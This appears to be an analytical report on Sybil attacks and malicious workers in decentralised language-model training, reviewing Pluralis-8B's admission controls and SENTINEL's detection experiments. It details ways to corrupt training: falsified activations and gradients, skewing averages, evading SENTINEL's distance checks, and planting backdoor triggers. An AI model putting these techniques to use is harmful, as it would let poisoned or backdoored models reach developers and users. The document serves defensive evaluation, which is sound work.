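| Each stage repeats the previous one | No malicious neighbours working together; honest server, first stage and last stage | About half the network's computing power; twice the layers per worker | False alarms; snooping |
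| Verde | One honest provider per job; a trusted referee | 3.3 to 9.5 times the computing in total, with two providers | Damage before detection; verifiers who don't check; not yet usable for pipelines |
| VeriLLM | An honest majority of the chosen verifiers, or one honest verifier with an expensive proof | About 1% | Works only for inference; an honest verifier outvoted by malicious ones |
| Random validators | Fewer than half malicious; everyone holds the whole model | 6% to 13% of computing power in the tests with 16 machines | Damage before a ban; attackers who return under new names |
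| Trusted reference data | An honest holder of good data; some honest workers | One reference gradient per update, or a trial of every gradient | Backdoors; false activations that waste honest work |
| Secure hardware | The manufacturer; physical security of every machine | Suitable processors, mostly in data centres | Physical attacks; poisoned data |
| Cryptographic proofs | Sound cryptography; the right program and inputs | At least 10,000 times the computing in early 2025 | Poisoned data; snooping |

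## How do open networks keep attackers in the minority?

Honest-majority assumptions are based on the number of workers, but on an open network nobody knows how many people control those workers. Suppose eight people each run one GPU at the same stage, and three of them are malicious. If each of the three registers their GPU twice under different names, the stage appears to have eleven workers, and the attackers control six. They have gained a majority without buying any hardware, with only three eighths of the computing power.

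In a Sybil attack, an attacker poses as many workers, for example by splitting one GPU among them. This defeats any rule that gives each worker one vote, including the median and SENTINEL's rule for cancelling flags. Weighting workers by the work they do would remove the advantage of splitting a GPU, but only if someone other than the worker measures the work.

### Douceur's argument

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that Sybil attacks are always possible "without a logically centralized authority", except under assumptions about resources and coordination that he considered extreme and unrealistic.

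A computer on the internet can identify other participants only by the messages they send. To check whether two names belong to different machines, it can simultaneously give each one a task that uses most of an ordinary machine's computing power, memory or bandwidth. This works if everyone has similar hardware. But if an attacker's machine is ten times as powerful as the weakest machine the network accepts, it can do ten tasks at once and pass as ten participants.

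The tests also have to happen at the same time, because a machine tested under one name in the morning and another in the afternoon can pass both times. Honest participants would therefore have to coordinate their tests across the whole network and repeat them as people join.

Asking existing participants to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs three recommendations, an attacker that already has three accepted identities can recommend as many more as it likes.

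Hardware in real training networks is very unequal. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a public training run in which the outside machines had between 80 GB and 2 TB of main memory. The median was 504 GB, so by that measure a typical machine could have passed as six of the smallest. GPU memory was a tighter limit, but about a fifth of the outside machines used the L40S, which has 48 GB, twice the 24 GB minimum.

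A trusted authority could solve the problem by giving every party exactly one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that *The Sybil Attack* does not explain how the authority would ensure this. About half of the papers in the survey either recommended certification or described the problem without offering a solution.

### Making identities harder to get

The simplest precaution is to admit only people the organiser knows or has screened. An attacker can't get around this by opening more accounts, but could still hack an approved participant's machine. The restriction also excludes most of the strangers whose idle GPUs make decentralised training attractive.

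Checking identity documents would let strangers join while making duplicate accounts harder to create. However, a passport shows only that a person exists, and an attacker may have paid that person to register.

Pluralis asks for much less. According to its *Running Agora*, a participant needs an access token from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, but giving Pluralis an email address is optional. Getting the token requires a Hugging Face account with a confirmed email address, so creating a second identity takes little more than a second email address.

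An attacker may not need a second identity to control several workers. Pluralis' software lets a participant with several GPUs run each one as a separate node, and Pluralis' *Points & Leaderboard* explains that the scores of all nodes under one Hugging Face account are added together. This suits a university with many GPUs, but it means that even perfectly enforcing one account per person wouldn't limit how many workers each person controls.

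Hardware requirements cost an attacker more, because every worker has to keep up with a real workload. But anyone who can pay can meet them by renting a GPU. Pluralis' *Agora Client* gives step-by-step instructions for renting an RTX 4090, a consumer card, written for people who have never rented one.

Reputation makes an identity slow to earn. Under the admission rule by Gorbunov and colleagues, for example, newcomers have to pass repeated checks before their gradients count. Without these checks, a reputation would reflect only how much work a participant claimed to have done.

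Pluralis' leaderboard is closer to this kind of unchecked reputation. Each node reports how much computation it has done, and earns extra credit worth $10^{15}$ operations for every hour online. An L40S running at 20% of its peak speed does that much work in only about 14 seconds, so someone who wanted a high score would gain far more by exaggerating the reports than by leaving idle machines connected. Pluralis says the points carry no financial reward so far, which leaves little reason to cheat.

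An attacker can also buy or steal a reputation. A Pluralis node keeps its contribution history after a restart if it uses the same key file, so anyone who obtains that file can continue under the same name. An attacker can also earn a good reputation honestly and then misuse it.

### What half a stage costs

Staking requires a deposit for each new identity. If every worker in the earlier grid of 16 stages with eight workers each had to deposit \$1,000, one attacker could fill four free places in a stage by depositing \$4,000. The attacker would also need four machines, which would cost about \$3,260 for four weeks at the \$1.212 an hour that Dolatabadi and colleagues estimated for a worker.

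An attacker who isn't caught gets the deposits back. At 5% annual interest, tying up \$4,000 for four weeks costs about \$15, so the machines are by far the larger expense. The deposits seriously deter an attacker only if the network is likely to detect the attack. With a 50% chance of losing all four deposits, the expected loss is \$2,000. As with Verde's referee, participants must also trust whoever decides that the attacker is guilty.

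Now suppose four different people hold the other four places. The attacker is one of five people at the stage but has half of the workers and half of the deposits, so an honest majority of people would be no protection. The assumption must instead be that, at every stage, the attackers are unable or unwilling to deposit as much money as the honest participants do.

Random placement makes it more expensive to capture a stage. By the exact calculation given earlier, up to 11 of the grid's 128 workers can be malicious without the risk that some stage loses its honest majority exceeding 5%. If each worker must deposit \$1,000, an organiser who relies on this is assuming that attackers will deposit no more than about \$11,000 in total.

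To hold an attacker with \$1 million to the same limit, the network would have to require a deposit of about \$91,000 per worker. Few owners of gaming GPUs could afford that, and the 117 honest workers would have to deposit about \$10.6 million in total. If a high deposit drives away honest participants faster than attackers, it can increase the malicious share of workers.

### Admission to Pluralis-8B

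Pluralis-8B is a useful case because the company behind it also developed SENTINEL, and Avraham and colleagues describe the run in detail. The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Outsiders contributed 330 nodes.

Pluralis ran a service called the Authorizer that decided who could join. It checked each machine's hardware and connection, assigned it to a stage and gave it a signed credential that other workers could verify themselves. The credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove a participant by declining to renew its credential.

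Pluralis let outside nodes into only the five middle stages, and at most about 60 at a time. Each of these stages had four Pluralis nodes and about twelve outside ones, so attackers would have needed eight of the twelve outside places to make up half of a stage.

This arrangement is much safer than sixteen stages of eight. If a quarter of the outsiders had been malicious and the Authorizer's choice of stage was effectively random, the chance that at least one of the five stages lacked an honest majority would have been about 1.4%, compared with 86% in the sixteen-stage grid. If a third of the outsiders had been malicious, the chance with five stages would have been about 9%.

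The run depended on Pluralis for that safety. Pluralis' dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power around the time outsiders were first admitted, and running all the trainer nodes. Its share later fell. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the first and last stages alone accounted for 30% of the total, and if Pluralis used the same hardware in the middle stages, it supplied about 56% overall. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized", though they hope to do without central orchestration eventually.

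### Why a minority could still do damage

An honest majority would not have been enough to protect Pluralis-8B. Every 20 steps, the workers at a stage averaged 5% of their parameters. Pluralis' own nodes did the averaging, but they used an ordinary weighted average, which a single malicious worker can shift by any amount. With sixteen equally weighted workers, one could add 0.1 to a parameter in everyone's copy by adding 1.6 to the value it submitted. Over 400 steps, or about five and a half hours, it could have altered every parameter in the stage.

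Each worker's weight depended on how many pieces of text it had processed since the last round. In the published pseudo-code, workers count these themselves, so a malicious worker could probably also have increased its influence by overstating its count.

The signals between stages had no obvious protection either. Avraham and colleagues describe no equivalent of SENTINEL's verifier nodes, and they write that once a node had joined, the operator had no privileged channel to "confirm that it is doing the work it was admitted to do". Pluralis monitored the run for exploding gradients and a rising loss. Its trainers reported the loss, but outside nodes reported their own gradient statistics, which an attacker could have falsified.

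The run's safety therefore depended on keeping attackers out. The Authorizer was supposed to reject any machine running modified software, but Avraham and colleagues don't explain how it could detect the modification. A machine's owner controls everything it reports, so a capable attacker could probably imitate the genuine program. Pluralis' *Overview*, from May 2026, lists defence against hostile participants as future work, "not yet implemented in Agora today". This is compatible with Avraham and colleagues' account, because the Authorizer mostly checks who is joining and what software they are running.

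Newcomers went through a kind of probation. For 400 steps they only received updated parameters, and for another 100 they processed real batches while their own parameters were left out of the average. Pluralis designed this to stop out-of-date machines from disturbing the run, not to test honesty, and removed newcomers that repeatedly failed to complete the averaging. A malicious newcomer could have started sending false activations after the first 400 steps, because trainers were already giving it batches.

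Getting banned wouldn't have cost an attacker much. Admitted participants waited a median of 5.8 hours, and the 500 steps of probation took about seven more, so a banned attacker with a new account would have needed about 13 hours to return to full participation. At \$1.212 an hour, that is roughly \$15 of machine time, compared with the \$1,000 deposit in the earlier example.

| Question | SENTINEL's design | Pluralis-8B |
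|---|---|---|
| Who admits workers? | The organiser, after an honest warm-up | Pluralis, through the Authorizer |
| Who coordinates the run? | Trusted verifier nodes or trainer nodes | Trainers and averaging nodes that Pluralis runs |
| Who checks workers' results? | The verifier nodes or trainers | No check of individual results described |
| What does misbehaviour cost? | A ban, usually after five flags | Loss of access, with a return possible in about 13 hours |
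| What malicious fraction is assumed? | Under half at every stage | None stated |
| What misbehaviour was reported? | Attacks that the researchers simulated | None |

Pluralis' newer system no longer sends batches through trainer nodes, but it still relies on a central directory. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, workers find each other through this directory, the Metadata Store, which runs on Pluralis' machines. Each worker signs its entries, which makes them harder to forge but doesn't show that its calculations are correct. The probation period in Pluralis' current instructions is 70 steps, down from 500.

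### Waiting lists and early arrivals

Participants sent 3.3 million requests to join Pluralis-8B, and the Authorizer rejected 99.98% of them, mostly because the run was full. The requests came from only 612 internet addresses, 208 of which got in at least once.

A queue like this slows down an attacker who wants many places, but it also protects attackers who are already inside. Outsiders filled the places within two days of the opening. Someone with 40 machines ready at the opening could have taken two thirds of the outside places, an average of eight in each of the five stages. The queue would then have kept honest newcomers out. Keeping 40 machines in until the run ended would have cost about \$40,000 at the earlier price.

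Turnover could produce the same result more gradually. The run recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures, including nodes that left and came back. Suppose that 33 of the 330 outside nodes had belonged to attackers who never disconnected, while honest participants came and went. The attackers would have made up only a tenth of the outside nodes that took part, but once all of them had joined, they would have held more than half of the 60 outside places. An organiser therefore needs to know the malicious share at each moment, which can be very different from the share among everyone who has ever contributed.

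Pluralis could reduce this risk by limiting how many places one account can hold at a stage, or by making long-standing participants give up their places from time to time. Both measures would hurt honest contributors too, and an attacker with enough accounts could evade the account limit. Forced departures would also lose training time, because every replacement has to download the stage's parameters and go through probation.

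### Screening and payment in other networks

Nous Research, which trains open models, uses the Solana blockchain to coordinate participants' machines in its Psyche network. But *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* said that providers of computing power for the test network would be screened centrally. According to the same announcement, either anyone or a chosen group of trusted participants can train a model.

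The screening probably protects against Sybil attacks better than the blockchain does. A blockchain makes the record of accounts hard to alter, but the record doesn't show whether ten accounts belong to one person. If Nous Research carried out the screening as planned, the test network relied on the company's judgement to keep attackers out, even though no single company controlled the record.

Nous Research trained a 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, on that network. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* concludes from this that large models can be trained over ordinary internet connections. This conclusion concerns bandwidth and scale. A run with screened participants would be little evidence of how many attackers an unscreened run would attract.

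*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a more open training run that produced a 72-billion-parameter model. Participants could join and leave without permission, and a mechanism called Gauntlet rewarded them and validated their contributions. The validation should discourage people from faking work for the reward, but, like a stake, it does less to deter saboteurs.

The finished model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size on standard tests, so any malicious participants didn't ruin it. This result can't show whether Gauntlet stopped many attackers or there were hardly any to begin with. *Covenant-72B* also suggests that future work explore alternatives to trustless participation, which would move back towards relying on knowing who the participants are.

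### Evidence about the attackers' share

Most of these safeguards, including hardware requirements, queues and deposits, make an attack more expensive but don't establish what share of participants are attackers. To estimate that share, an organiser has to judge how much money hostile people have and how badly they want to disrupt the run. A \$40,000 attack may be implausible against a hobby project but affordable for a company whose competitor is about to release a valuable model.

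Reserved places directly limit the attackers' share, as long as the organiser is honest. In Pluralis-8B, outsiders could hold at most about three quarters of the workers in a middle stage. To guarantee an honest majority whatever the 12 outside workers did, Pluralis would have needed to add 13 of its own. It would then have supplied most of the workers itself, which removes much of the benefit of opening the run to the public.

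Screening gives some evidence about the people who pass it, though how much depends on how well the organiser can spot liars. Participant counts give less evidence. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators for the 330 nodes, nearly two each on average, but they don't know many of the operators personally and may have counted someone with two accounts twice. Internet addresses are no better, because one person can use several and several people can share one.

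Knowing how many nodes each operator runs would be more informative than knowing the total. If the largest operator at a stage has two of the sixteen workers, it can't capture the stage alone, but if it has seven, it needs only one more accomplice. Many of the outside nodes in Pluralis-8B left at the same moment around step 40,000, which hints that they were not all independent. Avraham and colleagues suggest that an operator may have withdrawn, a cloud provider may have failed, or the network may have had a fault. In the first two cases, a single decision or failure would have affected many workers at once.

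The absence of reported attacks is also weak evidence. Fewer than 0.5% of the rejected requests were in a category that included modified software, but it also covered outdated software, unreachable machines and invalid tokens, so we can't tell how many people tried to cheat. The model's loss stayed close to that of a centrally trained comparison model, which makes a crude and sustained attack unlikely, but a gradual backdoor attack like the one by Ersoy and colleagues might not have shown up in the loss. When averaging worked badly around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, Avraham and colleagues blamed network problems at the outside nodes. They are probably right, but a worker that deliberately withheld its parameters would have produced similar symptoms.

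Random checks of completed work would provide better evidence. If an organiser repeats 29 randomly chosen calculations and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that less than 10% of the work was false during that period, because if 10% were false, the chance of 29 clean results would be $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7%. Every stage needs an honest majority, so the organiser would have to sample each one separately, which means 145 checks for the five middle stages of Pluralis-8B. It would have to choose the checks by worker as well as by batch, since a slow worker does little of the work but may still have a full vote.

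Even a thorough audit measures only how workers have behaved so far. Attackers who compute honestly for the first month would pass every check, and the organiser would count them among the honest majority until they started to cheat.

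## How well have the assumptions been tested?

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL against many attacks, but they always set the number of malicious workers at each stage in advance. The results therefore show how well the detector works at a given share of attackers, not whether a real network would stay below that share. The coordinators in the tests were always honest, so the experiments also provide no evidence about whether real coordinators can be trusted.

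### The main experiment

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the grid of 16 stages with eight workers each. After the honest warm-up, two workers at each of the 13 open stages were malicious, 26 in all. They started attacking in randomly chosen groups of six. The published percentages are consistent with four such groups, or 24 attackers per run. All the attackers in a run used the same method. The researchers tried 24 methods, 12 that attacked activations and 12 that attacked activation gradients.

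They report SENTINEL's *recall*, the share of attackers it caught, and its *precision*, the share of the workers it caught who really were malicious. These are some of the results on C4, a collection of web text, where the loss without an attack was 3.82:

| What the attackers did | Recall | Average steps to a ban | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activations with zeros | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
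| Sent activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 13 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Added noise to activations | 92% | 15 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Replaced activation gradients with random values | 100% | 1 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Replaced activation gradients with noise close to normal values | 75% | 102 | 3.97 | 4.22 |
| Reversed all signs in activation gradients | 0% | Never | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Flipped 1% of signs in activation gradients | 0% | Never | 3.99 | 3.98 |

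SENTINEL banned every attacker and no honest worker for nine of the twelve methods of falsifying activations. The bans took an average of 6.3 to 6.5 steps, which is close to the minimum, since a ban normally takes five violations.

SENTINEL did worse against false activation gradients. It caught every attacker for five attack methods and about three quarters of them for three more. It caught none for the remaining four, which changed the signs of activation gradients, and the final losses were between 3.89 and 3.99, about the same as without SENTINEL.

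Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm. These attacks did far less harm than the worst ones, but a rise of 0.17 in the loss is not negligible, since it makes the model's perplexity nearly a fifth higher. When they repeated two other experiments with five random seeds each, the final loss had a standard deviation of less than 0.01, so chance can't explain the difference. Without an attack, training the same model for 30,000 steps instead of 5,000 lowered its loss from 3.82 to 3.35. The rise caused by the attack is more than a third of that improvement.

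The results for flipped signs are also odd. Flipping 1% of the signs in activation gradients did more damage than flipping all of them. With activations, SENTINEL took about six steps to ban workers that flipped 1% of the signs, but 71 steps to ban those that flipped 30%. One would expect the larger change to be easier to detect. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't explain this, and it would be worth checking whether the percentages in the results match the definition of the attack.

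### Mixed attacks and larger models

In another experiment, three of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious. All 39 attackers started together, but each used a randomly chosen method. On the C4 text dataset, based on the percentages given, SENTINEL caught 36 attackers and mistook 7 of the 65 honest workers at those stages for attackers. It banned attackers after 78 steps on average. The final loss was 3.83, almost the same as without an attack, and results on two other text datasets were similar.

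The loss is a poor measure of harm to honest workers. In one run of the main experiment, on the FineWeb dataset, the attackers flipped 10% of the signs in their activations. SENTINEL had 100% recall but only 51% precision, which is consistent with flagging all 24 attackers and 23 of the 78 honest workers at the open stages. The model was barely affected, with a loss of 3.83, but in a network that pays participants, those 23 workers would have lost their income.

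Results with larger models were mixed. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on a grid of 64 workers, where three of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious. SENTINEL caught every attacker who used six of the eight attack methods, but none who added noise to activations or to activation gradients. Noise in activations raised the loss only from 3.72 to 3.74, while noise in activation gradients raised it to 3.81.

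On a grid of 256 workers, SENTINEL detected only 26% of the attackers who added noise to activations. The loss was 3.98, compared with about 3.90 for most of the other attacks on the same grid. Dolatabadi and colleagues call these losses comparable to those of runs without attacks, but they don't report one for this grid.

The largest model had 4 billion parameters and was trained by 176 workers. The attackers used a mixture of methods on activations, and SENTINEL caught 68.6% of them with a precision of 94.9%. The final loss was 3.71, slightly worse than the 3.67 reached without an attack.

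This run was also very short for a model of that size. With 96 texts of 1,024 word pieces in each of 5,000 steps, the model processed about 490 million word pieces, or one for every eight parameters. A common rule of thumb for training a language model is about 20 per parameter. Even the 30,000-step run with the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached only about 5. The experiments therefore cover the early part of training, when the loss is still falling quickly, and do not show how small attacks add up over a full run.

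Dolatabadi and colleagues summarise detection with the *F1 score*, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The paper's introduction claims F1 scores consistently over 90%, and its conclusion claims scores over 85%. Both claims are too strong, since the 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.6% and several other scores were near 80%. These scores are still good for a method that repeats none of the workers' calculations.

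SENTINEL also worked on two models with a different, *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each word piece uses only part of the network. It caught 92% of attackers on one and 97% on the other, with settings carried over from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. This is useful evidence that the settings aren't specific to one model, because Dolatabadi and colleagues had adjusted them separately for several other set-ups.

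### How many attackers were active together

The share of workers who are malicious can be much larger than the share attacking at any moment. The share attacking matters more for a method that compares workers with their own running average. The table gives both shares for the stages open to attackers. The last column leaves out earlier attackers on the assumption that they are already banned, so it can be too low when SENTINEL misses them.

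| Experiment | Malicious workers | Attackers who start together | Share of workers who start together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 25% | A quarter | 6% |
| Mixed attacks | 37.5% | All, with different methods | 37.5% |
| Collusion, up to the reported limit | 37.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| 4-billion-parameter model | 37.5% | 20% | 7.5% |
| SWARM, activations and gradients | 37.5% | 15% | 6% |
| Run of 30,000 steps | 50% | One | 1% |

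The collusion experiment is the most informative test of the honest-majority assumption. Three of the eight workers at each stage were malicious, and all three replaced activations with noise of roughly normal size. Dolatabadi and colleagues varied how many of the malicious workers attacked together. Detection remained effective when up to 60% of them did, but above that, SENTINEL wrongly accused many more honest workers.

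At 60% participation, an average of 1.8 of the eight workers at each stage were attacking. If the attackers were chosen at random, all three malicious workers would have been active at two or three of the thirteen stages, so SENTINEL could cope with three attackers at a few stages. But its precision fell as more of them attacked, even though honest workers were still a majority at every stage. An honest majority therefore does not ensure that SENTINEL judges workers accurately.

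The attackers in this experiment coordinated only the timing of their attacks. Their method draws random noise, so two attackers would normally send different values, which partly cancel out in the running average. Three workers who agreed to send the same false values would move the average further. In the mixed experiment, all 39 attackers were active from the start, but they used different methods, so they were also unlikely to pull the average in the same direction.

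The experiment with 50% malicious workers is even weaker evidence about coordinated attackers, because the attackers started one at a time. SENTINEL took a median of five steps to ban an attacker, with F1 scores between 81% and 89%. This shows that SENTINEL can remove many attackers one after another, but not that it can withstand half of a stage attacking at once.

### An attacker who knows the rule

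SENTINEL caught every attacking worker in the adaptive attack described earlier, where attackers keep their own copy of the running average. Each attacker falsifies an activation by taking the average from 22 steps earlier, moving it slightly towards a chosen target and adding a little noise.

This test is weaker than it looks because a signal built from the average is likely to be unusually close to the average, so SENTINEL can flag it for the same reason it can flag the copied average in the earlier example.

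The adaptive attack also erases the information the worker received about the text. Without verification, it harmed training about as much as crude attacks did, with a loss of 7.776 compared with 7.778 when attackers sent all ones or random values. These losses are probably close to that of a model that predicts each word piece from how common it is, without using the preceding text.

A more capable attacker would start from its honest activation, estimate all four distances and make the most harmful change that keeps each one within the permitted range. It could estimate the running average from its own honest signals. Alternatively, it could return an honest activation from another recent batch, as described earlier for the evasion bound. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test either attack.

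### The test on 128 separate machines

Except for the SWARM run, Dolatabadi and colleagues simulated all the workers on a few servers, using 8 to 24 GPUs for the grids of 64 to 256 workers. This is a sensible way to try many attacks, but it leaves out slow connections and machines that drop out.

The SWARM test used 128 separate rented cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time. Three of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious, and training lasted 2,500 steps. SENTINEL caught 75% of the attackers when they falsified only activation gradients, and 67% when they used a mixture of attacks on activations and gradients. Training continued normally in both cases, whereas the attacks disrupted it without SENTINEL. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the missed attackers to methods too weak to disrupt training.

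SENTINEL flagged no honest workers in either run. This is encouraging, since SWARM's random routing could in theory spread one attacker's errors widely enough to make a whole stage look malicious. But only 15% of the attackers in the mixed run coordinated their start, well below the 60% at which precision began to fall in the simulated grid.

The machines were also more alike than those in an open network, because all the workers at the open stages used T4 GPUs. Snewin estimates that in Node-0 a T4 would take 0.25 to 0.35 seconds to process a batch, while an RTX 3090 would take 0.04 to 0.07 seconds. The run therefore could not test what happens when attackers have the faster machines and so receive most of a stage's batches.

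The SWARM run introduced another possible weakness. To save bandwidth, workers sent compressed signals, which included a number for each token that the next worker used to restore a fixed part of the activation. SENTINEL leaves this number out of its checks because it varies a lot between batches. As the method is described, a malicious worker could change the number without affecting any measured distance, and the next worker would restore that part of the activation incorrectly. A trainer node could easily prevent this by supplying the number itself, because it has the original text.

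### What the experiments take for granted

All the experiments place the same number of attackers at every open stage. If a quarter of workers were malicious and workers were placed at random, at least one of eight stages would usually lack an honest majority, as the earlier binomial calculation showed. The published results provide little evidence about such a stage, because no experiment had half of a stage's workers sending false signals together.

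The experiments also rely on honest workers in the first layer and the last two layers, an honest warm-up, and honest verifier nodes. The results therefore apply only to networks where the organiser can supply these machines.

Every SENTINEL result above comes from the company that developed the scheme. The published accounts of Pluralis' public training runs, Node-0 and Pluralis-8B, don't describe any use of SENTINEL, so those runs can't be counted as further tests of it.

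Defences in this field have often passed their designers' tests and then failed against new attacks. El Mhamdi and colleagues devised an attack that defeated Krum within about a year, and Baruch and colleagues defeated its replacement, Bulyan, a year after that. SENTINEL may be more robust, but tests against attackers chosen by its own designers can't establish that.

### Are the tested shares standard?

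Dolatabadi and colleagues defend their choice of 25% to 37.5% malicious workers against the objection that it is unrealistic. They argue that such shares are standard in research on Byzantine workers, and list the percentages from eight papers, which range from 18.75% to 47.37%.

The highest figure is for the Bulyan paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues. Bulyan can't be guaranteed to withstand a malicious share that high, because *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives a condition that keeps the share under a quarter.

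The 47.37% figure may come from an experiment in which El Mhamdi and colleagues defeated Krum, an older rule that they attacked in the same paper. It matches 27 malicious workers out of 57, and 57 is the smallest group for which Krum's original guarantee allows 27 attackers. But 9 attackers among 19 workers give the same percentage, and Dolatabadi and colleagues don't say which experiment they mean. Bulyan's guarantee would not apply in either case.

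At least one other figure looks too low rather than too high. The list gives 30.55% for Karimireddy and colleagues, whose experiments included 11 malicious workers out of 25, or 44%. Dividing 11 by 36 gives 30.56%, so someone may have added the 11 attackers to the 25 workers, which already included them.

A more useful comparison is with Gorbunov and colleagues, whose listed figure of 43.75% matches their experiments with seven malicious participants out of sixteen. All seven attacked together, so at first the active share equalled the malicious share. In SENTINEL's main experiment, 25% of workers at the open stages were malicious, but only about 6% started attacking together. Both papers report the share of malicious workers, but SENTINEL's experiment tested its defence much less severely.

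Being standard in research also doesn't make a share of malicious workers likely in practice. Dolatabadi and colleagues add that the tests are meant to deter attackers and cover bad cases, which is a better argument. But they support it by saying that detection is nearly perfect when there are fewer malicious workers, and the collusion experiment they cite kept the number of malicious workers the same while changing how many acted together.

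### A stronger test

Researchers should set the pass marks for a stronger test before running it. They could allow the final loss to be up to 0.02 above that of a clean run, which is more than twice the largest standard deviation between random seeds that Dolatabadi and colleagues measured. Seven of the 24 methods in their main experiment, all attacks on activation gradients, raised the loss by more than this. Researchers could also allow the verifier nodes to ban up to 1% of honest workers. In the mixed experiment on C4, SENTINEL wrongly accused about 11% of honest workers.

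The organiser should also fix SENTINEL's settings in advance and publish them with the code. The same two marks would apply to most parts of the test:

| Part of the test | What happens | Additional pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers | Honest workers with mixed hardware join, leave and fall behind | None |
| Coordinated minority | Three of the eight workers at every open stage send the same false values together | None |
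| Random placement | A computer assigns 26 attackers to the 104 open places at random | All 29 runs that start with an honest majority at every stage pass |
| Chosen placement | Attackers choose their stage and when to act, first with three places and then with four | With four, the organiser notices within 100 steps and can restore a clean copy |
| Dishonest coordinator | One trainer node accuses honest workers and protects an accomplice | It can do neither alone, and others can identify it |
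| Outside attackers | An independent team knows the design and earns a reward for damage | A planted trigger raises unsafe answers by no more than 5 percentage points |

About six in seven random placements would leave at least one stage without an honest majority. The organiser could generate about 200 placements, which requires almost no computing, and run the 29 or so that satisfy the assumption. If all of them passed, the organiser could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such placements fail. It should also run some of the other placements to see how quickly a stage without an honest majority damages the model. Those runs would have no pass mark, because SENTINEL doesn't claim to handle such placements.

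When attackers choose their placement, three at one stage are still within SENTINEL's assumption, so it should stop them however well they coordinate. Four at one stage violate the assumption, so that version should test whether the organiser can notice and recover. Some of these attackers should also work across neighbouring stages to try to get honest workers banned.

The published version of SWARM would probably fail if a trainer node, which acts as a coordinator, were dishonest, because the pseudo-code lets a single trainer node ban anyone. A test with dishonest coordinators would therefore mainly evaluate improvements such as signed reports or several coordinators voting on each ban. It should include a trainer node that behaves well for most of the run before lying, since one that lies from the first step would be easier to identify.

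The outside team should be free to design attacks that nobody has listed, including slow ones, and to practise on its own copy of the system, as a real attacker could. A network that easily passes the loss mark could still fail the backdoor mark, which has to be tested in a separate fine-tuning run like the one by Ersoy and colleagues. In that run, the trigger raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 74 percentage points.

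Much of this testing would be affordable because the tests of coordinated, random and chosen placement can run on a simulated grid, and a smaller model would make the repeated runs cheaper. Only the designs that pass would need a test on separate machines. That test should use different types of GPU and include participants whom the organiser doesn't know.
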